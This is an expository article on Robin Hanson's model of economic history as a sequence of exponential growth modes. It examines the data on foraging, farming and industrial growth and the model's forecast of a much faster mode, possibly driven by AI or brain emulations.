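# Long-run growth as a sequence of exponential modes, and the forecast of a much faster AI growth mode

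## The claim, its origin and the measures it uses

The growth-mode model divides human economic history into a few long periods, each with its own steady growth rate, joined by comparatively short transitions to a much faster rate. Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University in Virginia, developed it between 1998 and 2000 and used it to ask whether another such transition lies ahead. *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes* (Hanson 1998) estimates that human economic output doubled about every 224,000 years under foraging and about every 909 years under farming. For industry, the model gives a long-run doubling time of 6.3 years. Growth therefore became almost 250 times faster with farming, and more than 140 times faster again with industry. If another transition brought a similar speed-up, output would double every one to three weeks.

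Nobody has observed a 6.3-year doubling time. In the late twentieth century, world output doubled roughly every 15 years, only about 60 times faster than under farming. Hanson's explanation is that the transition to industry is slow and was still under way in 2000, so the doubling time was still falling towards 6.3 years. The doubling time has not shortened since. Hanson puts the average since 1980 at 24 years in *How Much More Innovation Before Pause?*, a later post on his blog, Overcoming Bias. The International Monetary Fund forecasts world growth of 3.1% for 2026, according to ABC News' *IMF raises its forecast for world growth this year* (2026), which corresponds to a doubling time of about 23 years.

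### World product, growth rates and doubling times

World product is the market value of everything people produce in a year. Economic historians have direct estimates for only the last century or two. For earlier times they multiply an estimate of population by a guess at income per person. Because income per person stayed near subsistence for most of that time, world product before industry was roughly proportional to population, and the 224,000-year doubling time mostly reflects slow population growth. Hanson's 2008 essay in IEEE Spectrum, *Economics Of The Singularity*, puts the population at about 10,000 proto-humans two million years ago and about 4 million modern humans at the start of farming. That 400-fold increase amounts to between eight and nine doublings, each taking somewhat under a quarter of a million years.

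The growth rate is the percentage by which a quantity rises in a year. When that percentage stays constant, growth is exponential and the quantity doubles at regular intervals. An economy that produces 100 units and grows by 4.7% a year will produce 104.7 units after one year, about 200 after 15 years, 400 after 30 and 800 after 45. The third 15 years add four times as much output as the first, even though the growth rate is the same.

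The doubling time is 0.693 (the natural logarithm of 2) divided by the continuous growth rate. Output that doubles every *T* years grows by a factor of 2^(1/*T*) each year. The 15-year figure for the late twentieth century follows from De Long (1998), *Estimates of World GDP, One Million B.C.*, the main source of Hanson's data, which put world output at about $4.1 trillion in 1950 and $41 trillion in 2000, in 1990 prices. That tenfold rise is 3.3 doublings in 50 years, or one every 15 years. De Long's preferred series includes a large allowance for new kinds of goods, such as those that nobody could buy in 1800. Without this allowance, output rose about sevenfold over the same 50 years, and the doubling time is nearer 18 years.

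| Doubling time | Growth over one year | Remark |
|---|---|---|
| 224,000 years | 0.0003% | Foraging |
| 909 years | 0.08% | Farming |
| 15 years | 4.7% | Industry, as observed in the late twentieth century |
| 6.3 years | 11.6% | Industry, fitted long-run rate |
| 1 year | 2-fold | One doubling |
| 3 months | 16-fold | Four doublings |
| 1 month | about 4,000-fold | Twelve doublings |
| 2 weeks | about 67 million-fold | Twenty-six doublings |

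When doubling times are this short, small differences between them greatly change yearly growth. Hanson projects a doubling time of 1.3 to 2.3 weeks, which would multiply output in a year by about 6 million at the slow end and about a trillion at the fast end. These are annual rates, and the mode might not last a year. Hanson estimates that each past mode multiplied world product by between two hundred and several hundred. With a doubling time of two weeks, growth of that size would take about four months.

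In hyperbolic growth, unlike exponential growth, the growth rate rises with the size of the economy, so each doubling takes less time than the one before. If successive doublings take 100 years, then 50, then 25 and so on, infinitely many fit into 200 years, and the curve reaches infinity at a finite date. The best hyperbola Hanson could fit to world product reached infinity in 2004. In the growth-mode model, growth is exponential within each mode and accelerates in the transitions between modes, so the model does not imply such a date.

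### From a mailing-list note to a book

Before Hanson, attempts to fit a single curve to human history dealt with population. In 1960 Heinz von Foerster and two colleagues published a hyperbola that implied the population would become infinite in the early twenty-first century, and it became a standard warning against taking a fitted curve literally. David Roodman notes in Coefficient Giving's *Modeling the Human Trajectory* that Hanson was the first to look at economic output over a million years or more.

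Hanson's work on explosive growth began with a different idea of a "mode". In *Is a singularity just around the corner?*, Hanson (1998) proposed a theory about the supply of capital. It distinguished a slow mode, in which people's preference for consuming now limits the return on investment, from a fast mode, in which only the world's wealth limits how much they invest. In June of the same year, Hanson (1998) wrote to a mailing list, in *Long-Run Growth Trends*, that past growth looked like a sequence of exponential modes. He added that a faster mode might begin within 50 years or so, with a doubling time "between one month and four years".

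The first version of the full paper is dated 11 September 1998. Hanson returned to it a year and a half later and revised it repeatedly in 2000, shortening the projected doubling time and making the wording more cautious. In March, Hanson (2000), in *Singulatarian in Spite of Myself?*, circulated an abstract saying that readers "should expect" a doubling time of weeks within a century. Three weeks later, in a reply under the same title, Hanson (2000) added the growth of animal brains as an earlier mode and called the result a "fantastic and radical prediction". The May draft, which contains the figures at the head of this section, uses "may see" in its abstract, though its summary still calls a dramatic change likely. By December the doubling time had fallen from weeks to days, and the abstract of Hanson's *Long-term growth as a sequence of exponential modes* says the past pattern only "weakly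 suggests" it. Later writers usually cite the December version.

Several popular accounts followed. In *Robin Hanson: The Next Really Big Enormous Thing*, Finney (2004) forwarded an essay by Hanson to another mailing list. In it, Hanson narrowed the next doubling time to between seven and sixteen days. Hanson had concluded in another essay that a single new technology was unlikely to push the economy quickly into very fast growth, because the world takes a long time to absorb even something as widely useful as the computer. Finney asked how this conclusion fitted with his forecast that one technology would do so.

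The 2008 essay in IEEE Spectrum gives a speed-up of 60 to 250 times and a next doubling time of "a week to a month". Those ranges do not quite match if one starts from the essay's current doubling time of 15 years. Fifteen years divided by 250 is about three weeks, and divided by 60 it is three months. Getting down to a week requires starting from the fitted doubling time of about six years, so the forecast depends on whether one uses the observed or the fitted rate for industry.

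The same essay names brain emulation as a technology that might bring the change. A brain emulation, or "em", is a computer model of a particular person's brain, built from a scan of its cells and their connections and accurate enough to respond to any input as that person would. An em could do that person's work, and manufacturers could copy it as fast as they could build the hardware to run it. Hanson's book *The Age of Em* (2016) describes the society that ems might form, in which the economy doubles every few weeks or months.

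Hanson returned to the forecast in less specific terms after the release of ChatGPT. In *AI Risk Again*, on Overcoming Bias, he wrote that if past trends continue, the transition will come at some point in the next few centuries and last about a decade, after which the economy may double every few months or faster. *Contra Hanson on AI Risk*, a critical reply, quotes him naming artificial intelligence as the most likely cause, perhaps as emulations and perhaps "in more alien forms".

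### Three claims inside the forecast

The forecast combines three claims: that economic history consisted of distinct exponential modes, that another mode is likely, and that this mode would be about a hundred times faster than the present one. One can accept some of these claims without the others, and the evidence for each is different.

Better data could in principle settle whether history had separate growth modes. The main rival view is that growth accelerated more or less continuously, as larger populations produced more ideas, which in turn supported larger populations. Holden Karnofsky compares the two views in Cold Takes' *A note on historical economic growth* and finds that both, when extended forward, imply a dramatic acceleration this century. He thinks the case for taking such an acceleration seriously would be a bit weaker if it had to rest on separate modes.

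Three past growth modes do not imply that another is likely. In the May 2000 draft, Hanson makes the forecast conditional on a faster mode being possible, and allows that the economy may instead be approaching fundamental limits. Hanson's expectations have since shifted. In Overcoming Bias' *Turn the Ship, or Abandon It*, the default forecast is an economic decline that starts in about 40 years and lasts several centuries, because falling fertility shrinks the population and with it the economy, and a shrinking economy produces fewer innovations. Cheap machines with human-level abilities could keep growth going if they arrived before the decline went too deep, but Hanson expects that deadline to be difficult to meet. Someone could therefore accept the historical account and still think the next change in the growth rate will probably be downward.

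The hundredfold factor also assumes that the next speed-up will resemble the earlier ones. A much smaller speed-up would still be a break with everything since the industrial revolution. Hanson considers a "slow" next mode with a doubling time of two years, which would still multiply world output a million-fold in 40 years if nothing stopped it. The June 1998 note gave an even wider range of speed-ups, from less than four times to 180 times, relative to the observed doubling time of 15 years. The choice of formula for joining the modes largely explains why the forecast later narrowed to a few weeks. In the May 2000 draft, Hanson fits the same data in two ways. His preferred formula gives a next doubling time of 1.3 to 2.3 weeks, while a simple sum of exponentials, which needs an extra mode between farming and industry, gives a range from under three weeks to four years.

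## What counts as a growth mode

Hanson treats only a handful of the world economy's thousands of large changes as fundamental. In the May 2000 draft, he explains that at any time some activities grow much faster than the economy as a whole, but nearly all of them slow down once they are big enough for the size of the economy to limit them. Very rarely, a fast-growing process changes the economy so deeply that the process keeps its growth rate and total growth speeds up to match. A growth mode is the long period in which one such process determines the economy's growth rate.

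Suppose an old sector makes up 99% of an economy's output and doubles every 900 years, while a new sector makes up the other 1% and doubles every 15 years. Total output grows by about 0.12% a year, which is hard to tell apart from the old rate. After a century the two sectors are roughly equal in size and the economy grows by 2.3% a year. After two centuries the new sector makes up 99% of output and the economy doubles about every 15 years, though neither sector's growth rate has changed. If the new sector had instead slowed to the old rate on reaching 5% of output, total growth would have risen for less than forty years and then returned to the old rate.

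Farming seems to have followed the first course. The model puts the change from foraging to farming at about 5000 BC, but farming populations had been growing exponentially for several thousand years before that. For most of that time they were too small to affect the total. This makes a new mode hard to recognise early, because any fast-growing sector could be one until it slows down.

### One-off gains, waves and catch-up growth

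Most improvements raise the level of output without permanently changing its growth rate. Anton Howes, a historian of the Industrial Revolution, describes this pattern in the discussion of Garfinkel's *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?* (2020), an essay on whether growth was already accelerating before industrialization. When tractors replace ploughs, the first few hundred farms gain a lot and later ones gain less, until every farm has a tractor and the gains end. Governments cannot cut tariffs below zero, and conquerors run out of land. If such a change raises output by 30% over thirty years, it adds almost 0.9% a year to growth over that period and nothing afterwards. Steady growth over centuries comes from many of these finite gains arriving close together, so a new mode would have to change how quickly they arrive.

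One gain of this kind came after 1500, when potatoes and maize from the Americas fed a population surge across the Old World. This surge may have made the start of the industrial transition look stronger than it was. Garfinkel calls it a fluke that obscures the period's underlying growth, though one could also see it as a result of better ships and navigation.

A general-purpose technology, such as electricity, is one that many industries can use. Its spread produces larger gains than the tractor's did, but the gains eventually stop too. Income per person in the United States has grown by an average of 1.7% a year since 1820, and Roodman (2020), in *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate*, describes that growth as remarkably steady. Electrification came in the middle of this period and was probably one of the things that kept American growth at its existing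 rate.

Hanson (2004), in *The Next Really Big Enormous Thing*, puts electricity on a list of famous innovations that did not start a mode. Fire, writing and printing presses are on it too. The evidence for leaving them out is uneven:

- **Fire** belongs to the foraging mode, but Hanson's series has only two population estimates for the whole period before 10,000 BC. If fire had sped up growth for 50,000 years, the data would not show it.
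- **Writing** appeared about 5,000 years ago, well into the farming mode, and output went on growing at about the same rate. This is better evidence, but still weak. The AI researcher Paul Christiano points out in the discussion of Garfinkel's essay that the usual estimates do show faster growth after AD 1 than before it, and that a 50% error in the population of AD 1 would matter a great deal to that comparison.
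- **Printing** is the hardest of the three to place. It spread through Europe shortly before growth began to accelerate, and scientific journals later depended on it. Under Hanson's definition it can be a precondition for the industrial mode without being the process that set the new rate.

Computers meet half of the definition of a growth mode. Hanson noted in 2000 that computer hardware had been doubling every one to two years for decades. Yet the essay in IEEE Spectrum finds that world growth was fairly steady from 1950 to 2003, with no short-term acceleration attributable to a particular technology. It explains this by diminishing returns: a complex product has thousands of parts, so even a very large improvement in one of them usually improves the whole only slightly. For example, a computer with twice the power for the same price is not much better at word processing.

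In *Reality and Fantasy in Economic Revolutions* (Cato Unbound, 2006), Hanson applied similar reasoning to the writer Richard Florida's claim that a new "creative" economy was replacing the industrial one. Hanson replied that most growth comes from tiny changes people make to millions of procedures as they use them. Computers might still turn out to be the early, small stage of a new mode, but world growth has not yet sped up to match them.

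China's economy grew by nearly 10% a year for about three decades after 1980, doubling roughly every seven years. That is close to the 6.3-year doubling time that Hanson's model gives for industry in the long run, but China could grow so fast largely because it was adopting machines and methods that richer countries had already developed. As the gap narrowed, its growth slowed to about half the earlier rate, much as Japan's had slowed before it. World growth did not rise to match China's either. A growth mode can start in one small part of the world, as industry did, but its growth has to continue at the same rate once there are no richer countries left to copy.

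### Why a faster mode did not start earlier

If the economy was capable of growing faster, it is puzzling that it did not do so thousands of years sooner. The simplest answer in Hanson's draft is that a new mode cannot work until the economy reaches a certain size, density or level of technology. In the 2004 essay, Hanson guesses that farming may not have been feasible until foragers lived densely enough, and that industry may have needed enough farmers.

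The draft's other answer is that people may discover a new mode by chance as they try things, with the number of attempts proportional to the size of the economy. When an economy grows exponentially, each doubling period contains about as many attempts as all earlier periods combined. A discovery is therefore unlikely while the economy is far below a certain size and hard to avoid once it is far above it, so the transition should also come at roughly a given scale under this explanation. Hanson sees some support in the roughly staircase-shaped graph of growth rates against world product. On this reading, the edge of each step marks the size at which the next mode became possible.

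The Industrial Revolution is hard to explain by scale. It began in Britain, which had a tiny share of the world's population. China had roughly thirty times as many people and was similarly advanced, but historians generally think its technology hardly progressed in the same period. Garfinkel adds that countries of similar size grow at very different rates. For much of its history, South Korea's economy may have grown about ten times as fast as North Korea's, and the obvious reason is institutions. The scale explanation could still hold if chance decided where the discovery happened, or if the threshold was a level of technology that Europe reached first.

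Garfinkel gives more weight to barriers other than size. Before coal was widely used, people got nearly all their energy from plants, which they ate, fed to animals or burned, and this limited how much they could produce. Garfinkel summarises the economic historian Robert Allen's account, in which growing trade made English wages unusually high while coal was unusually cheap, so inventing labour-saving machines was profitable. Growth then supported further invention and became self-sustaining. Allen's account also contains a threshold, but world product would be a poor guide to how close the economy was to it.

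### Science as the process behind industry

The definition suggests looking for the process behind a mode among things that were already growing at the new rate while the economy as a whole was still growing at the old one. For industry, Hanson looks for processes that doubled every 6 to 15 years before the transition. Factories, the obvious candidate, fit the preferred version of the model badly, because there the new mode's contribution does not overtake the old one's until 2020, long after farming had shrunk to a small part of the economy. Much of the economy outside farming would then have to count as part of the old mode.

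Measures of science fit better. The number of scientific journals has doubled about every 15 years since around 1750, when world output took about a century to double. Broader measures grow faster and narrower ones more slowly. For example, the number of engineers in the United States doubled every 10 years, and the number of "important" discoveries every 20. Hanson suggests that the process behind industry may have been a new way of spreading knowledge. In the farming era, seeds and tools passed mainly between neighbouring places. Science connected specialists in the same subject wherever they lived, and they could describe their findings in words. A later version of the idea, which Econlib (2007) quotes, adds that growth took off when intellectuals began to gain status by being clear instead of ambiguous.

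The economic historian Joel Mokyr reached a related view with a different argument. *The Intellectual Origins of Modern Economic Growth* (2005) traces the Industrial Revolution to the programme of Francis Bacon, the seventeenth-century philosopher who wanted organised research to serve practical ends.

Hanson says that the match in timing and growth rates supports the hypothesis "only weakly", and that seems right. With measures that double every 10, 15 or 20 years to choose from, finding one that matches the economy is not surprising. The number of journals also doubled only about every 30 years in roughly their first century, from 1650 to 1750, and then grew faster, whereas the definition would require a constant growth rate. Science also probably came too late to explain the first part of the acceleration. Garfinkel attributes early modern growth in Europe and China mostly to expanding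 markets and new crops.

Industrial growth may not have come from a single process. Garfinkel lists seven ways in which farming societies differed from modern ones, including their energy sources, transport, education, financial institutions and attitudes to commerce. Christiano objects that a long list makes a sudden break less likely, because separate causes would tend to change at different times and produce gradual acceleration. Garfinkel replies that the changes seem to have come within a few centuries of each other, and that some probably caused others. If so, industry could still be a distinct era, but it would not fit Hanson's picture of one fast process pulling up the rest.

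### S-curves and ceilings

Growth within an era can be described as a steady exponential or as a burst followed by near-stability. In 1960 the ecologist Edward Deevey plotted human population on logarithmic scales and drew a series of rising waves for toolmaking, farming and industry. Hanson remarks that later authors who drew similar graphs took each wave to be such a burst, apparently without noticing that simple exponentials could produce the same picture.

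Garfinkel calls the reading with bursts a "three s-curve" model. Growth surges after a breakthrough, then slows as people use up its possibilities, until eventually another breakthrough comes. An era like this has no characteristic doubling time. Its average growth rate depends on how long the slow final stretch lasts, so dividing one era's average by another's does not give a speed-up factor in Hanson's sense. One commenter on the essay adds that growth will fall back towards zero if people have already made most of the possible transformative inventions. Recent data fit this description better than they fit Hanson's preferred model, because world growth has slowed since the late twentieth century instead of speeding up.

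Garfinkel thinks the most likely description that doesn't involve hyperbolic growth is that growth within each era was irregular and hard to characterise, but its rate had a rough upper limit. Human evolution and changes in climate probably explain most of the variation in forager populations. Farming societies could grow faster because they cleared land, spread and improved crops, and accumulated draft animals, but their dependence on plants for energy still limited their growth. Holden Karnofsky likewise calls growth in the farming era "perhaps pretty chaotic" in Cold Takes.

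This account keeps the three eras and the two great accelerations but gives much less reason to expect the next acceleration to be of a similar size. If growth usually ran well below its limit, the average growth rates of past eras are a poor guide to how far each limit rose. Pre-industrial data are too poor to show whether growth within an era was smooth, slowing or erratic, and Garfinkel's preference rests mainly on what historians say about how these societies worked.

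### The missing theory

David Roodman, an economist who has modelled long-run growth as a hyperbolic process with random shocks, raised a theoretical objection in the same discussion. He finds it quite plausible that growth accelerates in episodes, but knows of no compact theory that produces them. He uses "theory" to mean one or more differential equations, which state how fast something changes given its present state. Hyperbolic growth has a very short one, in which world product *y* grows at the rate *s* × *y*^*B*, where *s* and *B* are constants. Growth is exponential if *B* is zero and hyperbolic if *B* is above zero.

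The simplest version of Hanson's model adds up several exponentials, each with its own starting size and growth rate. Roodman acknowledges that one can derive such a sum from a set of linear differential equations, although Hanson does not do so. In the plainest case, each sector grows in proportion to its own size, independently of the others. The difficulty is that every later revolution must already have been present in minute form among our ape-like ancestors two million years ago, needing only time to become visible. In Hanson's sum, industry doubles every 15 years and becomes the largest term in 1903. Traced back to 10,000 BC, it would have been about 10^239 times smaller than in 1903, and worth far less than a single grain of wheat.

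A minimum scale would remove this absurdity, because industry would not exist until the economy was large enough for it. But Hanson offers that explanation only in words. The formula he fits to the data has no threshold, so it describes a different history from the one in his explanation.

Other economists have modeled growth that changes from one regime to another. Garfinkel points to several examples, including models in which an industrial sector overtakes farming once technology is mature enough, and others in which investing in education becomes worthwhile only after workers have enough machinery. Day and Walter's *Economic Growth in the Very Long Run* models a series of phases, with probabilities that a society will switch between them and the possibility of collapse. The two-sector models can explain how farming gave way to industry, but they start with both sectors already specified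 and include no third sector whose growth rate one could predict.

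## How two million years of world product were estimated

In 1998, De Long built most of the world product series used in the growth-mode model from population figures, a rule for inferring earlier incomes, and an allowance for new kinds of goods. Hanson kept De Long's figures from 10,000 BC onwards and replaced the older ones with two figures he chose himself. Those two figures largely determine the growth rate of the foraging mode.

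### De Long's method

De Long took his population figures from a 1993 paper by the economist Michael Kremer. Kremer used Deevey's 1960 estimates for three dates before 10,000 BC and relied mostly on an atlas by Colin McEvedy and Richard Jones for later dates. McEvedy and Jones jokingly admitted, in a passage quoted in Roodman's article for Coefficient Giving, that they had occasionally "pulled numbers out of the sky." De Long thought another authority would have served as well because nearly all the published series agree, but he warned that this does not make them correct. Roodman points out that later authors copied or adjusted earlier figures, so the agreement is weak evidence.

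The next step was to estimate income per person, which the economic historian Angus Maddison had already done for the world from 1820 to 1992. Until about the Second World War, population grew faster when income was higher, and each extra percentage point of yearly population growth was associated with about $1,165 more income per person, in 1990 prices. De Long interpreted this as a Malthusian relationship, in which people who produce more than they need to survive raise more children. He then used it to infer income before 1820 from the rate of population growth. This gives about $340 a year when population was almost static, as in deep prehistory, and $494 when it grew by about 0.13% a year, as around AD 1000.

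The last adjustment was for new goods. Maddison valued past output at recent prices, which does not account for the narrower choice people once had. De Long estimated that three-quarters of today's spending goes on kinds of goods that did not exist in 1800. In some growth models, real output is proportional to purchasing power multiplied by the number of different goods available. If only a quarter of today's range existed in 1800, output has grown four times as much since then as the standard figures show. De Long says he chose this factor "somewhat arbitrarily". Spread over two centuries, it adds about 0.7% a year to growth. He uses 1990 prices, so the adjustment lowers past incomes and leaves recent ones almost unchanged.

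| Year | Population (millions) | Income per person, unadjusted | Income per person, adjusted for new goods | World product, adjusted (billions) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000,000 BC | 0.125 | $340 | $92 | $0.01 |
| 10,000 BC | 4 | $344 | $93 | $0.37 |
| 5000 BC | 5 | $381 | $103 | $0.51 |
| AD 1 | 170 | $404 | $109 | $18.5 |
| 1000 | 265 | $494 | $133 | $35.3 |
| 1500 | 425 | $512 | $138 | $58.7 |
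| 1800 | 900 | $722 | $195 | $175 |
| 1900 | 1,625 | $1,263 | $679 | $1,103 |
| 2000 | 6,272 | $6,103 | $6,539 | $41,017 |

### How errors would affect farming and industry

Roodman doubts the income rule. De Long derived it from a period when Malthusian conditions were breaking down and applied it to periods when they still held. Some of the incomes in his regression were interpolated. He also smoothed population growth by averaging three neighbouring intervals without weighting them by length, so his growth rate for AD 1 gives a 13-year interval as much weight as a 200-year one.

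Maddison later published estimates for some of the same dates, and they differ from De Long's. Between AD 1 and AD 1000, unadjusted income rises from $404 to $494 under De Long's method but falls from $467 to $453 in Maddison's estimates. By 1500, Maddison's figure rises to $566, while De Long's hardly changes. De Long's rule also produces some odd results. Between 1100 and 1300, his estimate of world product falls by a fifth while population rises by an eighth, only because population growth had slowed.

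These errors barely change the average growth rate of the farming era. From 5000 BC to 1500, world product doubles about every 950 years in De Long's preferred series and about every 1,010 years in his alternative series, which holds income constant before 1500. Both are close to the 909 years in Hanson's fitted model. The choice of income estimates matters more for growth within the era. With Maddison's incomes and Kremer's populations, the doubling time falls from about 1,700 years in the first millennium AD to 500 years between 1000 and 1500. In De Long's series it falls only from about 1,070 to 680. Maddison's figures would therefore suggest an earlier or more gradual start to the industrial transition, which would affect its date and transition power (the number that sets how sharp the switch is).

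Population errors could be much larger. HYDE, a database that climate modellers use, gives the uncertainty of world population as 5% either way for 1900, 25% for 1700, 75% for AD 1 and 100% for 10,000 BC. If the estimates for 5000 BC and 1500 are right but the true population in AD 1 was 75% lower than estimated, population doubled every 450 years between AD 1 and 1500. If it was 75% higher, population doubled every 2,900 years. The average growth rate over the whole farming era would be the same in both cases, because slower growth on one side of AD 1 would be offset by faster growth on the other. The data are therefore much better evidence for the average growth rate of the farming era than for the claim that growth was steady.

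An error near the start of the era would matter more. De Long mentions one source, Blaxter, that puts the population of 5000 BC about eight times higher than the others do. If that were right, population would have doubled only about every 1,900 years from then until 1500. It would also have grown quickly before 5000 BC, and the farming transition would have to be dated earlier in the model.

The new-goods adjustment mainly affects estimated growth in the industrial era. World product doubled every 25 years on average between 1800 and 2000 with the adjustment, and every 34 years without it. Roodman leaves it out because the variety and quality of goods also improved before 1800, and nobody has measured by how much. Including those earlier improvements would make estimated growth in the farming era faster and the speed-up from farming to industry smaller. Hal Finney told Hanson in March 2000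 that he was "alarmed" to find such a factor in the data. Hanson's draft did compare its fit with one that used De Long's unadjusted series.

Newer research has improved estimates for a few countries more than for the world. The Maddison Project, which continues Maddison's work, has revised income estimates for Western Europe but did not recalculate the global totals in the update that Roodman uses. Estimates for France are now good from 1280 onwards, based on wages and prices from sources such as the records of work on Chartres Cathedral. Such evidence can show when growth began to accelerate in the leading economies, but it does not change the estimated growth rate for the foraging era.

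### The two figures behind the foraging rate

Deevey estimated how much land people inhabited and multiplied it by a likely population density. For 300,000 BC, he assumed 85 million square kilometres and 0.012 people per square kilometre, which gives about a million people. This method almost automatically produces slow growth, because people gradually spread to new continents while the assumed density stays low.

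Hanson rejected Deevey's figures as "forty year old speculations from a single source" and replaced them with two others. The first, from a genetic study by John Hawks and colleagues, is a population of about 10,000 in two million BC. The second, which Hawks and colleagues accepted from a 1984 paper by Kenneth Weiss, is half a million at some time between one million and 500,000 BC. Hanson placed it at 750,000 BC.

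The finished series has 54 points, about forty of them from AD 1 or later. Only three fix the foraging rate: Hanson's two figures and the 4 million people of 10,000 BC. The few points between then and 5000 BC already show faster growth, which the model attributes to farming. The doubling times follow directly from the three populations:

| Source | Interval | Population growth | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
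| Deevey | 1,000,000–300,000 BC | 125,000 to 1 million | 233,000 years |
| Deevey | 300,000–25,000 BC | 1 million to 3.34 million | 158,000 years |
| Deevey, then McEvedy and Jones | 25,000–10,000 BC | 3.34 million to 4 million | 58,000 years |
| Hanson's replacement | 2,000,000–750,000 BC | 10,000 to 500,000 | 221,000 years |
| Hanson's replacement, then McEvedy and Jones | 750,000–10,000 BC | 500,000 to 4 million | 247,000 years |

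In Hanson's version the two intervals have nearly the same doubling time, as they should if foraging was a single exponential mode. But this match depends on the date he chose for the middle point, when half a million people were alive. If that date was one million BC, the doubling time lengthens from 177,000 years in the first interval to 330,000 in the second. If it was 500,000 BC, the doubling time shortens from 266,000 years to 163,000. Both dates are within the range that Hanson reports. Hawks and colleagues also accepted Weiss's figure partly because it agreed with exponential growth, so the figure is not an independent test of exponential growth.

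Roodman sees no reason to think the newer numbers are better than Deevey's. A genetic estimate gives the size of the breeding population from which living people descend, and many other humans may have been alive at the time. Weiss instead multiplied area by density, as Deevey did, and seems to have made a mistake. He states a population of half a million, but 34.5 million square kilometres at 0.28 people each comes to 9.65 million, about twenty times as many. When Roodman wrote to him, Weiss readily assumed that the paper contained an error. If the larger total were right, the population would have shrunk by more than half before 10,000 BC. If the printed density is wrong, the half million may be correct.

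The average foraging growth rate is not very sensitive to the first population figure. Roodman gives Hanson's first figure as 20,000 instead of 10,000, which lengthens the average doubling time from about 230,000 to 260,000 years. A tenfold error in either direction would put the doubling time between about 166,000 and 374,000 years, so growth under farming would still be between 180 and 410 times faster. Deevey's own figures give an average of 198,000 years. Even with large errors in the first population figure, growth therefore sped up more than a hundredfold from foraging to farming, provided that the foraging rate is averaged over the whole period. The claim that growth was steady within that period is weaker.

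### The fit to the older figures

In the March 2000 draft, Hanson fitted his model to Deevey's accelerating figures and found two modes before farming instead of one. The draft's tables survive because Finney quoted them in a reply on the mailing list. In the preferred version, the first mode had a doubling time of 1.37 million years and the second had one of 130,000 years. The speed-up between them was 3.4 "doubles", meaning that the doubling time halved 3.4 times, becoming about 11 times shorter. The farming and industrial modes came out almost exactly as they did later.

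A second table, for the simple sum of exponentials, lists the early doubling times as "515K yrs" and "13K yrs". The second entry must be a misprint for about 138,000 years. The table lists the speed-up between the two modes as 1.9 doubles, and 515,000 divided by 2^1.9 is about 138,000. The next row gives a similar figure, since 860 years multiplied by 2^7.3 is about 136,000. A doubling time of 13,000 years would also mean that world product doubled 47 times during the mode, but the table lists 4.7 doublings.

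In his March abstract, Hanson claimed a speed-up of more than a hundredfold for only "the last two modes". In April, after new population figures had removed the 11-fold step, he claimed it for every mode after animal brains. The 11-fold step would have implied a doubling time of about seven months for the next mode, while the other two past speed-ups imply a little over two weeks.

The 11-fold step rested on weak statistical evidence. The model dated the switch between the two early modes to 691,000 BC, but Deevey's series has only one figure before then, which is not enough to estimate a growth rate. The fitted doubling time was longer than the whole series, and Hanson had to set the sharpness of the transition by hand. Dropping the extra mode was reasonable, but the regular hundredfold pattern that remained depends on a choice between two poor data sets.

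### Radiocarbon evidence on foragers and early farmers

Archaeologists can now estimate growth without assuming a population density. Larger populations leave more charcoal, bone and other datable material, so researchers add up the radiocarbon dates from a region and use the resulting curve as a rough measure of population. Older material has had more time to decay or wash away, which makes growth look too fast. *Why are population growth rate estimates of past and present hunter–gatherers so different?* notes that correcting for this loss lowers the long-run growth rates, and that studies also differ in how they calculate them.

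Zahid and colleagues reported in 2016 that foraging societies and societies taking up farming both grew by about 0.04% a year over thousands of years. *Amplitude of travelling front as inferred from 14C predicts levels of genetic admixture among European early farmers* later found a similar rate for Europe and the Near East, 0.044% a year, or 0.034% after correction for lost material. Its curve stays close to a single exponential from the last foragers into the farming period, but rises above it for about 500 years as farming spread through most of Europe.

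These rates correspond to doubling times of about 1,600 to 2,000 years, which is far faster than Hanson's foraging mode and only about half as fast as his farming mode. If the late foragers and the first farmers grew at the same rate, the 250-fold step between the two modes did not happen when people took up farming. But foragers cannot have grown this fast for long, because at 0.04% a year two people would have more than 4 million descendants after about 36,000 years. The most likely explanations are that populations were recovering after the last ice age, or that long periods of growth alternated with crashes. Hanson's doubling time of 224,000 years could then still be a fair average over two million years, but it would not describe how foragers usually grew.

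Skeletons suggest a sharper break when farming arrived. *The Neolithic Demographic Transition in Europe* infers population growth from the share of young people among the dead, which rises when birth rates are high. This share shows no trend among the last foragers, which is consistent with a stable population. After farming arrived, it indicates that the population grew for about 720 years and then stayed relatively stable for nearly 1,000.

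The two results may be compatible. The skeleton study counts time from the local arrival of farming, while the radiocarbon curve combines places where farming arrived at different times, so many local bursts could add up to a smooth line. If so, the steady growth that Hanson's farming mode assumes would exist mainly in the total, and the farming doubling time would partly reflect how fast farming spread.

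*Demographic interactions between the last hunter-gatherers and the first farmers* uses another model and radiocarbon dates from Denmark, Iberia and Japan to study how farmers and foragers affected each other. It puts the initial ratio at about one farmer to seven foragers in each place, and farmers began to noticeably reduce forager numbers at around that ratio. In Hanson's fit, the transition power for farming made that transition sharp. He attributed this to competition for land and labour, and competition at such an early stage is consistent with his explanation.

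### Genetic evidence and the disputed bottleneck

For earlier periods, researchers rely on the genomes of living people. Differences between the copies of a gene show roughly how long ago they had a common ancestor, which is more recent in small populations. From this, geneticists infer an "effective" population size, roughly the number of breeding individuals, which is usually well below the total.

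Their results do not look like steady growth. *Khoisan hunter-gatherers have been the largest population*, which analyses 14 whole genomes from Africa, Europe and Asia, finds that effective population fell between two million and 500,000 years ago and recovered by 200,000 years ago. It later fell again, by about 90% among the ancestors of Europeans and Asians. In Hanson's series, world population grows 50-fold during the first part of the earlier decline.

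The genetic curves call for caution partly because the method assumes a single population whose members mate at random. *A structured coalescent model reveals deep ancestral structure* finds that a history in which two ancestral populations separated and later mixed fits human genomes better. If a method ignores separation and mixing, they can appear as changes in population size. The curves therefore give little reason to believe in a steady foraging mode, but they also cannot provide a replacement growth rate.

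In *Genomic inference of a severe human bottleneck* (2023), Hu and colleagues analysed 3,154 genomes with a new method called FitCoal. They concluded that human ancestors fell to about 1,280 breeding individuals around 930,000 years ago, close to Hanson's middle point, and stayed near that level for 117,000 years. Hanson's exponential implies about 350,000 people at that time.

If the world's whole population had been around 10,000 at the end of the bottleneck, it would have needed to double about every 93,000 years to reach 4 million by 10,000 BC. Growth under farming would then have been about 100 times faster than under foraging, instead of almost 250 times. A single foraging mode would also no longer fit, because the population would have had no net growth for more than a million years before the bottleneck ended.

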